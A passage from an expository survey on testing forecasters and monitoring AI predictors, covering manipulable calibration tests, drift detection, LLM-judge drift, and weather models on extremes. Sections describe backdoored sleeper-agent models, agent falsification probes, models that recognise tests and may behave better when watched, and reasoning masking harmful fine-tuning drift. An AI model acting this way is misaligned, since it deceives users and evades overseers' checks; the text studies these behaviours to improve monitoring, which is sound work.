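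Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 from calibration to a very wide class of tests. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a short proof. Suppose a test runs for a fixed number of rounds, uses only the forecasts and outcomes, and gives an expert who knows the true process at least a 1 − ε probability of passing, whatever that process is. Consider a game in which an ignorant expert chooses a theory, trying to pass, and nature chooses a process. If nature had to reveal its choice first, the expert could announce that process and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, an expert who can randomise does essentially as well by moving first. The expert can therefore pick theories at random in a way that passes with probability as close to 1 − ε as desired, whatever process nature chooses.

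A test that wrongly rejects informed experts 5 per cent of the time will pass a suitably prepared but ignorant forecaster about 95 per cent of the time. This result applies to a sequential calibration test on yes-or-no forecasts if the test runs for a fixed number of rounds.

The theorem proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't show how to compute it, and Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a lot of computation to manipulate. The forecaster must also know the test, or at least how the tester will choose it. No strategy passes every possible test at once, and forecasts that pass one test may remain far from the true probabilities. Passing is therefore weak evidence of knowledge if the forecaster prepared for that particular test, and better evidence if the forecaster did not know what the test would be.

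### Ways to screen out the ignorant

Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that no random strategy can be sure of passing. The expert must submit a complete theory in advance, including its forecasts after histories that never happen. The tester fixes an infinite list of reference sequences such that every finite run of outcomes begins at least one of them. For each strictness level k, the tester groups all other sequences that begin like the i-th reference sequence into a set. The shared beginning is long enough that the theory gives this set a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i). The test rejects the theory if the actual sequence is not on the list but belongs to at least one of these sets at every level k.

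If the theory is true, the chance of this is at most 1/2^k for every k, so it is zero. But for any random choice of theories, there are sequences on which the expert is certain to fail. A version of the test that can reject after finitely many rounds keeps this property, but it has a small chance of rejecting a true theory.

The protection is weak in practice. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, or that a passing theory must be close to the truth. For any finite list of processes the tester considers plausible, an expert can choose theories that would be unlikely to fail under any of them.

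Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to restrict which processes can generate the outcomes. Sandroni and Shmaya prove that if the tester and the expert both know that the outcomes are exchangeable, a test that looks only at forecasts and outcomes can reject uninformed forecasters, but it needs infinitely many rounds. With any finite number, the impossibility result still holds. This has little to do with how much there is to learn. Someone who uses Laplace's rule will eventually forecast almost exactly as well as an expert on any exchangeable process, but can still fail the infinite test. The approach can't help detect a regime switch, because assuming exchangeability rules one out.

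Comparing several experts is more practical, and Olszewski and Sandroni point to work on testing them simultaneously. This can work because, if one expert knows the true probabilities, Ville's inequality implies that a rival's forecasts have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever giving the observed outcomes 20 times the probability that the expert's forecasts give them. In the rain example, the informed forecaster would take about 16 days on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to one over someone who always says 50 per cent. At least one expert must be informed, since otherwise the comparison only identifies the least ignorant one. The experts must also disagree before the critical round.

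Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, treat expertise as the ability to find things out, and screen experts with a contract. The candidate receives a payment, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. One of their examples has two possible outcomes and two possible models, each giving a 75 per cent chance to a different outcome. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right model 75 per cent of the time. If the payment is £45 and the penalty is £100, a charlatan who thinks the models equally likely expects to lose £5 and refuses the contract. An expert who starts with the same belief can run the study, which cuts the chance of paying the penalty from 50 to 37.5 per cent. The expert therefore expects to gain £7.50, before subtracting the cost of the study.

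A charlatan who is confident in one of the models will still accept the contract, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter charlatans for every belief they might hold. If experts cannot learn anything new, no contract deters any charlatan without also deterring some experts. The person offering the contract must also know roughly how much an expert can learn and at what cost.

### Pursuing other ends while staying calibrated

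An informed forecaster may have reasons to mislead. Jain and Perchet study an expert who knows the true probabilities and whose client trusts the forecasts as long as the past ones pass a calibration test. The expert loses a lot by failing the test and so wants to stay calibrated.

They find that calibration allows the expert's forecasts to be vaguer than the truth but not more extreme. The expert can give the same forecast in rounds with different true probabilities, as long as that forecast equals their average. In one example, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5 or 95 per cent. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site for longer. Of the strategies that keep it calibrated, the best for the platform is to announce only 15 or 85 per cent. When the true chance is 5 per cent, it announces 15 per cent eight times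 out of nine and 85 per cent the ninth time. When the true chance is 95 per cent, it does the reverse. The "15 per cent" forecasts are then correct on average, since eight parts of 5 per cent and one part of 95 per cent average 15 per cent. Yet on one day in nine, the platform tells users that a good market is likely when it is unlikely, or the reverse.

The expert can do as well as someone who publicly committed in advance to the most profitable rule for revealing information, provided the process is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time) and its long-run averages converge. An ignorant forecaster can also stay calibrated but generally cannot guarantee as good a result, because a forecaster must know the truth to choose which parts of it to blur.

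Replacing the calibration test with a learning rule does not remove the problem. Jain and Perchet prove that a client who acts on calibrated forecasts has no long-run regret compared with any fixed action, so trusting such forecasts is reasonable by that standard. But if the client ignores the test and favours whichever actions have done best so far, the expert can gain at least as much as under the test, and sometimes more.

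Blurring becomes easier to hide as critical rounds become rarer. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 5 per cent in 9,990 ordinary rounds and 95 per cent in 10 critical ones. A forecaster who says 5.09 per cent in every round is calibrated, because that is the average chance. Saying 5 per cent throughout would be wrong by only 0.09 percentage points on average, far too little for a test to detect in 10,000 rounds. With a single critical round, the average error would be even smaller. In Jain and Perchet's model, calibration limits only the forecasts that an expert uses in a lasting share of rounds, so one false forecast does not affect the expert's long-run calibration.

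A client who knows which rounds are critical can check them separately. If the forecaster puts the risk of disaster at 5 per cent each time, the chance of three or more disasters in ten critical rounds should be about 1 per cent. Three disasters would therefore be good evidence of deception, but the client would have that evidence only after relying on the forecaster in all three.

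## Monitoring when outcomes arrive late or never

Calibration tests and most change detectors need outcomes, which can arrive late or never. A lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default, and nobody checks most of a language model's answers. Monitoring then has to rely on the inputs, the predictions, a few checked outcomes, or measurements of the predictor's internal state.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

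*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis from patient records. If the patients become younger on average, the inputs change but the model still works, because it learned from many young patients and their risk is easier to predict. If a new microbial strain is especially severe in children, patients with the same records as before have a different risk. Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift, and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes concept shift.

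A monitor can detect covariate shift by comparing new inputs with old ones, but this does not work for concept shift. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are employees and half are self-employed:

- Before: 2 per cent of employees default, and 10 per cent of the self-employed.
- After: 10 per cent of employees default, and 2 per cent of the self-employed.

A credit model that favours employees gives every applicant the same score as before, although employees are now the riskier half of applicants. The inputs and predictions look the same, and even the overall default rate stays at 6 per cent. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example showing that monitoring how much each input contributes to a model's predictions cannot reveal concept shift either.

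Every method that estimates accuracy without outcomes therefore needs an added assumption. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the assumption must leave exactly one possible new relation between inputs and outcomes. Otherwise, no one can work out an arbitrary predictor's new accuracy, even with perfect knowledge of the old relation and the new inputs.

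Two common assumptions meet this condition but can give different answers. Suppose 10 per cent of a clinic's patients have an infection, and 90 per cent of infected patients and 10 per cent of the others cough. A rule that diagnoses the infection only in patients who cough is right 90 per cent of the time. The share of patients who cough then rises from 18 to 50 per cent. Another clinic may have begun referring its coughing patients. If patients with and without a cough are each as likely to be infected as before, the rule's accuracy has fallen to 74 per cent. Alternatively, there may be an epidemic. If infected and uninfected patients each cough as often as before but half of all patients are now infected, the rule's accuracy is still 90 per cent. The clinic cannot tell which explanation is right from the share of patients who cough.

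Garg and colleagues' own method uses the predictor's stated confidence. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old predictions below it equals the old error rate. The share of new predictions below it is then their estimate of the new error rate. If 8 per cent of the old predictions fell below the threshold and 20 per cent of the new ones do, the estimated error rate rises from 8 to 20 per cent. The estimate is right only if the share below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift. On various image and language datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method can give a warning before a critical round if the predictor has become less confident. It would miss the lender's problem, because the credit model's stated confidence has not fallen.

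### Weighting past errors by their inputs

The conformal tests described earlier can raise an alarm when only the inputs have changed, because any such change violates exchangeability. WATCH avoids many of these alarms by weighting each past error according to how much more or less common its kind of input has become. If half the patients used to be over 60 and three-quarters are now, past errors on patients over 60 get a weight of 1.5 and the rest get 0.5. The p-value is the weighted share of errors larger than the new one, with ties broken at random. A sceptic then bets against the uniformity of these p-values, as before.

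This main test needs outcomes. A companion test bets only on the inputs, and its wealth determines when the reweighting begins. Comparing the two helps to diagnose a change:

| Companion test (inputs only) | Main test (needs outcomes) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The inputs have changed, but reweighting has compensated |
| No alarm | Alarm | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed |
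| Alarm | Alarm | The inputs have moved too far from the record for reweighting to work |

In an experiment with American medical-expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of inputs after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The predictor's 90 per cent intervals remained reliable, so the alarm raised by the ordinary conformal test was unnecessary. WATCH raised no alarm. They also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three datasets. With at most a 1 per cent chance of ever giving a false alarm, WATCH needed 116 to 190 outcomes on average to detect the change, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the intervals' miss rate directly. When the methods instead had to average 20,000 rounds between false alarms, WATCH's advantage was much smaller, and it had none on one dataset.

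The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the relation is unchanged and that the weights are correct, so an alarm may mean only that the weights are wrong. Early versions of the paper also left out the condition that new data must not depend on the order of past data once the past values are known. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding a counterexample with three observations, and the condition holds in the setting they monitor.

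Before a critical round, the companion test could show that recent inputs differ from those in the record, but it is too slow to react to the critical input itself. The bets in WATCH multiply the sceptic's wealth by at most 1.5 per round, so the wealth needs at least 12 rounds to grow from £1 to £100, however strange the inputs are. The main test cannot use the critical round until that round's outcome is known.

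### A few true outcomes among many predicted ones

Sometimes outcomes are available at a price, for example if a doctor reviews a patient's full record. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, combine a few such outcomes with cheap guesses about all the others. A second model guesses every outcome, and a reviewer checks a random fraction π of them. Let e(y) be the factor by which a bet multiplies the sceptic's wealth if the outcome is y. The new factor is

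e(guess) + (c/π) × [e(truth) − e(guess)],

where c is 1 if the reviewer checks that round and 0 if not.

For example, a sceptic might test whether a predictor fails at most 1 per cent of the time, using a small bet that multiplies wealth by 1.099 after a failure and by 0.999 after a success. The reviewer checks 10 per cent of rounds. If the second model wrongly guesses that the predictor failed, wealth is multiplied by 1.099 in an unchecked round and by 0.099 in a checked one. The average factor is 0.9 × 1.099 + 0.1 × 0.099 = 0.999, the correct factor for a success.

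The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds even when the guesses are inaccurate, although poor guesses slow detection. The method assumes that the reviewer picks rounds at random with known probabilities and finds the true outcome. A company that checks only the answers its customers complain about doesn't meet this condition.

The bets must also be small so that a correction never takes more than the sceptic has. With 10 per cent of rounds checked, a failure can pay at most about 1.11 times as much as a success. In the example, a checked failure that the second model did not predict only doubles the sceptic's wealth, so turning £1 into £20 would take about five such failures.

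Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a model that identifies types of forest cover, with the true type available for only about 0.5 per cent of cases. They gradually corrupted the data to raise the model's error rate. The combined method detected the rise much sooner than a test using only the checked cases. A test that treated the guesses as true outcomes raised a false alarm even earlier, before the error rate had passed the permitted limit. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) also found that adding bets on unlabelled cases made a change easier to detect in simulations where only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed.

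Unlabelled cases can also be used to learn how the inputs have changed over time. In *Model-X Change-Point Detection of Conditional Distribution*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2025) start with a small set of past cases whose outcomes are known. For each possible date of a change, they fit one model to the cases before it and another to the cases after it, and they record the largest difference between the two models. They then repeat the calculation many times, each time giving every case a random date drawn from the dates on which cases with similar inputs tend to occur. If the true dates produce a larger difference than almost all the random ones, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. This assumes that the unlabelled cases give a good estimate of when each kind of input occurs. The method works on a completed record, so it is better suited to deciding whether to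 retrain a model than to raising an immediate alarm.

Before a critical round, any of these methods could use a few outcomes to detect a failure that had already begun in ordinary rounds, but not one that occurs only in the critical round.

### When the judge changes

Companies often use one language model, the judge, to score another's answers. If the scores fall, either the answers have become worse or the judge has become stricter, perhaps because its provider updated it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people scored before monitoring began. The judge regularly rescores a randomly chosen answer from this set. These answers and their human scores never change, so only a change in the judge can cause a lasting change in the gap between its scores and the human ones.

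One e-process monitors the system's scores and another monitors the gap on the anchors. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the system alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the system. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the system's scores and can set off the system alarm first.

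Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items from two datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. With 200 anchors and a rescoring after every fifth item, it detected a real change of judge model in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. With 50 anchors and a rescoring after every 20th item, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second.

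According to Li, the usual practice is to compare recent gaps with the baseline using a z-test at the 5 per cent level, and to repeat the test with each new observation. This raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams where nothing had changed on the first dataset, and in 67 per cent on the second. The 5 per cent limit applies to a single test, so 27 independent tests would already have a 75 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The anchor e-process raised a false alarm in about 3 per cent of streams, against a limit of 10 per cent.

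The method assumes that the human scores remain a valid standard. If people's idea of a good summary changes, the judge's scores may no longer match their views, even though the judge hasn't changed and its gap on the anchors stays the same. The anchors are also less likely to reveal a change in the judge that affects only one topic. When both alarms sound close together, the method attributes the problem to the judge even if the system has also become worse, so someone has to recalibrate the judge before trusting its scores again.

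Li found that when answer quality fell mildly on just one topic, separate tests for each topic detected the decline, but a test that pooled all topics never did, even when the more expensive judge scored 30 per cent of items. A decline confined to high-stakes rounds would be similarly hard to detect in pooled scores. Before a critical round, the anchors could show that recent scores are unreliable, but not how the system will behave in that round.

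### Warnings before a run ends

Some software agents work through a task in many steps, and a judge can score each step before anyone knows whether the task will succeed. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) turn such scores into an alarm with a controlled false-alarm rate. They use past runs with known results to estimate, after each step, how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. They then find the highest value this ratio reaches in each successful run and set the alarm threshold so that few successful runs would ever cross it.

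The method needs at least 59 successful runs to limit false alarms to 5 per cent of successful runs with 95 per cent confidence. With fewer, it never raises an alarm. On one dataset, stopping doubtful runs early preserved up to 90 per cent of an agent's accuracy while using 80 per cent of the tokens.

Of the methods so far, this one is best suited to stopping a critical action in time, because it can raise an alarm while the agent is still preparing the action. It assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and its guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures. If high stakes change how the agent works, or if the judge doesn't recognise the kind of mistake involved, the scores may look normal until the end.

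### Drift in a language model's disposition

Monitoring a language model may mean checking whether its general tendencies have changed, such as its willingness to refuse dangerous requests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls these tendencies the model's disposition. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. In the main test, the models then answered 30 questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data, each in six wordings, about whether they would seek more resources or influence than their task required. Another language model classified the replies as acceptable or not.

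Kaplan first had each version of the models answer every question twice, to measure how much the results varied when nothing had changed. Over 40 comparisons, the two sets of answers differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, and the 95 per cent interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. The smallest shift that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned step by step before answering. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, which has no reasoning phase. Halving these figures would require four times as many questions.

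Differences in rare behaviour take far more data to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

The table shows the main results for Qwen. The middle columns give the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice. The last column shows how far fine-tuning moved the model's internal activity along a direction that separates power-seeking responses from others, as a percentage of the shift in the fully harmful version. Kaplan measured this with a published method.

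| Harmful share of training answers | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers barely changed until the harmful share reached 90 per cent, but with reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the share rose. Llama's rate of acceptable answers fell by 19 points when the harmful share was 75 per cent and by 31 points when it was 100 per cent.

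A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. At a 75 per cent share, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop from 21 points to 5. Fewer than 2 per cent of replies gave an acceptable answer after unacceptable reasoning, so deliberate concealment was rare. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training more influence. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the drop, which gives the first explanation some support, but this result was less certain.

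Training Qwen on entirely correct advice still shifted its internal power-seeking reading by about 2 units, where 1 unit is the further shift caused by fully harmful advice. When 25 per cent of the advice was harmful, the reading shifted by about 2.2 units in total. The extra 0.2 units is weak evidence of harm, because two training runs on the same data can differ by 0.16 units. An observer with only one reading, and no matching harmless version to compare it with, could tell that the model had changed but not whether the change was harmful.

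Before a critical round, these tests could show that an update had changed the model, if testers use the same reasoning setting as the critical round or try several. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and finding no change with reasoning on does not justify relying on the model with reasoning off.

The study used two small models, three kinds of disposition and questions in a chat format. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately and did only one training run for most of the harmful shares. Results also varied by up to 3 points between servers, which matters for the comparisons with reasoning on. Nobody yet knows whether reasoning hides drift as well in larger models.

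### Switches without drift

Kaplan's model with a 75 per cent harmful share behaves differently when someone turns off its reasoning, although its weights stay the same. A language model's behaviour can also be conditional on something in the prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts the best-known demonstration, from January 2024, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave one year and harmfully when it gave a later one. The models kept this behaviour after safety training.

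A change detector run on such a model over 10,000 prompts from the earlier year would raise no alarm, because nothing had changed. Comparing the model with a saved copy of itself would not reveal the behaviour either. To detect it, someone has to try a prompt that triggers it or find a sign of it inside the model.

Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple probe could provide such a sign. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the method. The researcher gives the model pairs of contrasting prompts, one true and one false, and records its internal activity at one layer. The average activity for the true prompts minus the average for the false ones gives a direction,

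u = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false),

where h is the vector of activity at the end of the prompt. For a new prompt, the probe's score is the inner product of h and u, which measures how strongly the activity points in that direction. Neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the pairs used to build the probe.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that these probes distinguished triggered states from normal ones with an AUC above 99 per cent. The AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. This is a strong result, but it comes from models deliberately trained to switch. A switch that arose another way might not leave the same sign.

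A high AUC also doesn't guarantee good detection when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by software agents had an AUC of 97.9 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent on neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. These rates apply to each turn, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the run. At a 2 per cent rate, 20 independent neutral turns have a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

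If these rates applied to a single critical round with a 10 per cent prior chance of falsification, an alarm at the 2 per cent setting would raise that chance to 76 per cent. The absence of an alarm would lower it only to 4.7 per cent at that setting, and only to 8.3 per cent at the 1 per cent setting. A user could therefore reasonably stop after an alarm, but the absence of one would offer little reassurance.

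AgentDecept replayed records of agents based on Google's Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's internal activity instead of the agents' own. This is useful when an agent's internals are unavailable, but it can reveal only what the record contains. Xie argues that monitoring should start from observable records because internal readings are specific to each model and often inaccessible.

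A probe on the acting model can give a signal in the critical round after the prompt arrives and before anyone uses the answer, which is an advantage over every method that waits for outcomes. In earlier rounds, however, a model that has not yet encountered its trigger may be in a normal state, so normal readings from those rounds are weak evidence of what the trigger would do.

### When a model recognises a test

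Testers can simulate critical rounds to look for conditional behaviour, but the model may respond to signs that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports earlier findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests from transcripts and often identify their exact purpose. Kaplan reviews work which found that larger models tend to be better at recognising tests, and the benchmark *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this ability in the most advanced models. Kaplan also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

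A model can recognise a test without acting differently. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. Kaplan's questions were rated 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests, yet those that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. This is some evidence that recognition did not distort the results, but Kaplan did not study a model that hides drift on purpose.

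If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise count towards a bound on its failure rate. As calculated earlier, 299 simulations of a critical round without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of 1 per cent. If the model recognised nine-tenths of them, only about 30 would count, and the bound would rise to 9.5 per cent. If it recognised all of them, the simulations would give no bound.

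Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use, which would make them harder to recognise, and taking readings of the model's internal activity, but did not test either defence. Testers could also change that activity during the test. In 2025, Hua and colleagues showed that such a change made a model behave as it did with real users, even though they had trained it to behave differently when it recognised a test. This method requires access to the model's internals, and Hua's team already knew how the model behaved outside the test.

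## How real forecasters have done at turning points and extremes

Weather models, economists, hospital alerts and bank risk models have all done well in ordinary times and then badly in a crisis. Showing that predictors generally do worse when it matters is harder, because people examine forecasts most closely after a disaster and don't give the same attention to those that were right about an uneventful week. For example, after an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public. The scientists won their appeal in 2015.

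Counting every extreme event, including the forgotten ones, removes the bias that comes from relying on memory. But the count can still be unfair if it leaves out the times when nothing extreme happened.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts only on cases in which an extreme event occurred favours forecasters who always predict extremes. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give an example in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. Both parts are normally distributed around zero. A perfect forecaster announces the predictable part, while an extremist always adds 2.5 to it.

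| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes, because those usually occur only when the unpredictable part is high too. When the outcome is y, the predictable part averages y/3, so the perfect forecast is too low by 2y/3 on average, even though nobody could have made better use of the information. Its average shortfall is 1.3 when the outcome is 2, and grows to 2 when the outcome is 3. The problem largely disappears when most of the outcome is predictable.

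To test forecasters fairly, testers must choose cases using only what people knew beforehand. For example, they can take all the days on which a forecaster predicted record heat and see what followed. They can also fix a threshold in advance and score every day's forecast, but only on what it implies about values above the threshold. A forecaster who gives a high chance of record heat then gets a worse score if the day is mild. On this kind of score, where lower is better, the perfect forecaster in the example gets 0.018, the one who always forecasts the average gets 0.019, and the extremist gets 0.575.

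The best two scores are so close that it takes many cases to tell those forecasters apart. In some of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, a standard score covering all values identified the better forecast more reliably than scores that concentrated on extremes.

The same rule applies to critical rounds. It is fair to judge a river forecasting service on the days when the river was already high, because anyone could have picked out those days in advance, but it is unfair to judge it only on the days when a flood followed.

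### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Physics-based weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained versions of a model called FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out all samples with very low pressure in the tropics. This removed about a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data, and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong cyclones kept.

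They tested all the versions on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023. The versions whose training data included strong cyclones forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, but somewhat underestimated their strength. The versions trained without strong cyclones forecast that the storms would almost stop strengthening near the highest intensity in their training data. If a storm was already past that intensity when the forecast began, these versions predicted it would weaken.

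These versions were about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of cyclones. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they predicted a moderate storm. Sun and colleagues describe the model as "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate". The failure depended on the storm's strength, so no check on ordinary weather would have revealed it. The forecaster's dilemma is an unlikely explanation, because a model that did well on Category 5 storms only by exaggerating every storm would have done badly on the weaker ones.

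The results were better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data. The model still forecast that Category 5 storms in that basin would intensify, and for three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific it did about as well as with the full data. Strong storms outside the tropics had equally low pressures but did not help the model, probably because different physical processes drive them. A model may therefore be able to forecast an event that is new to a region if its training data include similar events produced by the same process elsewhere.

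*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, forecast cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Because the comparison on sudden turns includes only storms that did turn, a model that predicted too many turns would have an advantage.

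### Local records for heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied a much larger set of extremes. They counted a reading as a record if it was more extreme than any reading at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave could produce many heat records.

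The baseline was HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all readings, the AI models GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and those two and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, forecast wind better. But for record-breaking readings, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a reading broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

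The growing errors are weak evidence of a cap, because Lerch and colleagues' perfect forecaster shows the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and also ran tests that took false alarms into account. For any given share of records caught, HRES's record forecasts came true more often than GraphCast's. HRES also had smaller errors in the cases where both models had forecast a record.

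But these models forecast different things. AI models of this type learn to minimise their average squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. HRES simulates one possible outcome, which may be extreme even if the average is not.

The main comparison also measured the AI models' errors against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather they were trained on, but measured HRES's errors against the European Centre's own estimate of current conditions. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for two-day forecasts in 2020, using the same reference for every model. For heat and cold records in ERA5, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but larger errors when the European Centre's estimate was. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

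The choice of score can also reverse the ranking. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models on the same data from 2022. The team includes the lead author of the earlier study. HRES was generally best when they scored only the records that occurred, but worst at longer lead times on a score that also penalised false alarms. The table converts their results into counts for every 100 records that occurred.

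| Model | Heat records caught | False heat alarms | Wind records caught | False wind alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |

For heat, HRES caught 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms, so it was the better basis for warnings if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For wind, the break-even ratio is about two. The score that ranked HRES last can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, whereas many warning services need a score that penalises the miss more.

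Biegert and colleagues found that all four models were about equally informative about coming extremes and differed mainly in how often they predicted them. A user of an AI model could therefore catch more records by warning whenever the forecast came close to one. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same kind of statistical correction to every model and found that the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that this correction was fitted to the same data used for the evaluation, so users may gain less in practice.

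### Newer models that forecast probabilities

Newer AI models generate an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes from which a user can estimate the probability of a record-breaking event. They can therefore be compared directly with physics-based ensembles, and three studies from October 2026 compared them with the European Centre's ensemble.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) evaluated forecasts of record heat in 2022. They scored the forecast probability of a record at every place and time, whether or not one occurred. Three days ahead, the AI models WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen scored 24 and 21 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble. Statistically correcting the ensemble improved its score by only 14 per cent. The uncorrected ensemble predicted too few records. About 148 occurred for every 100 that its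 probabilities implied, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2.

Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the AI models. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. However, judging forecasts only on records favours those that tend to predict temperatures that are too high. The corrected physics-based ensemble did as well as the AI models on this measure, but it predicted too many records overall.

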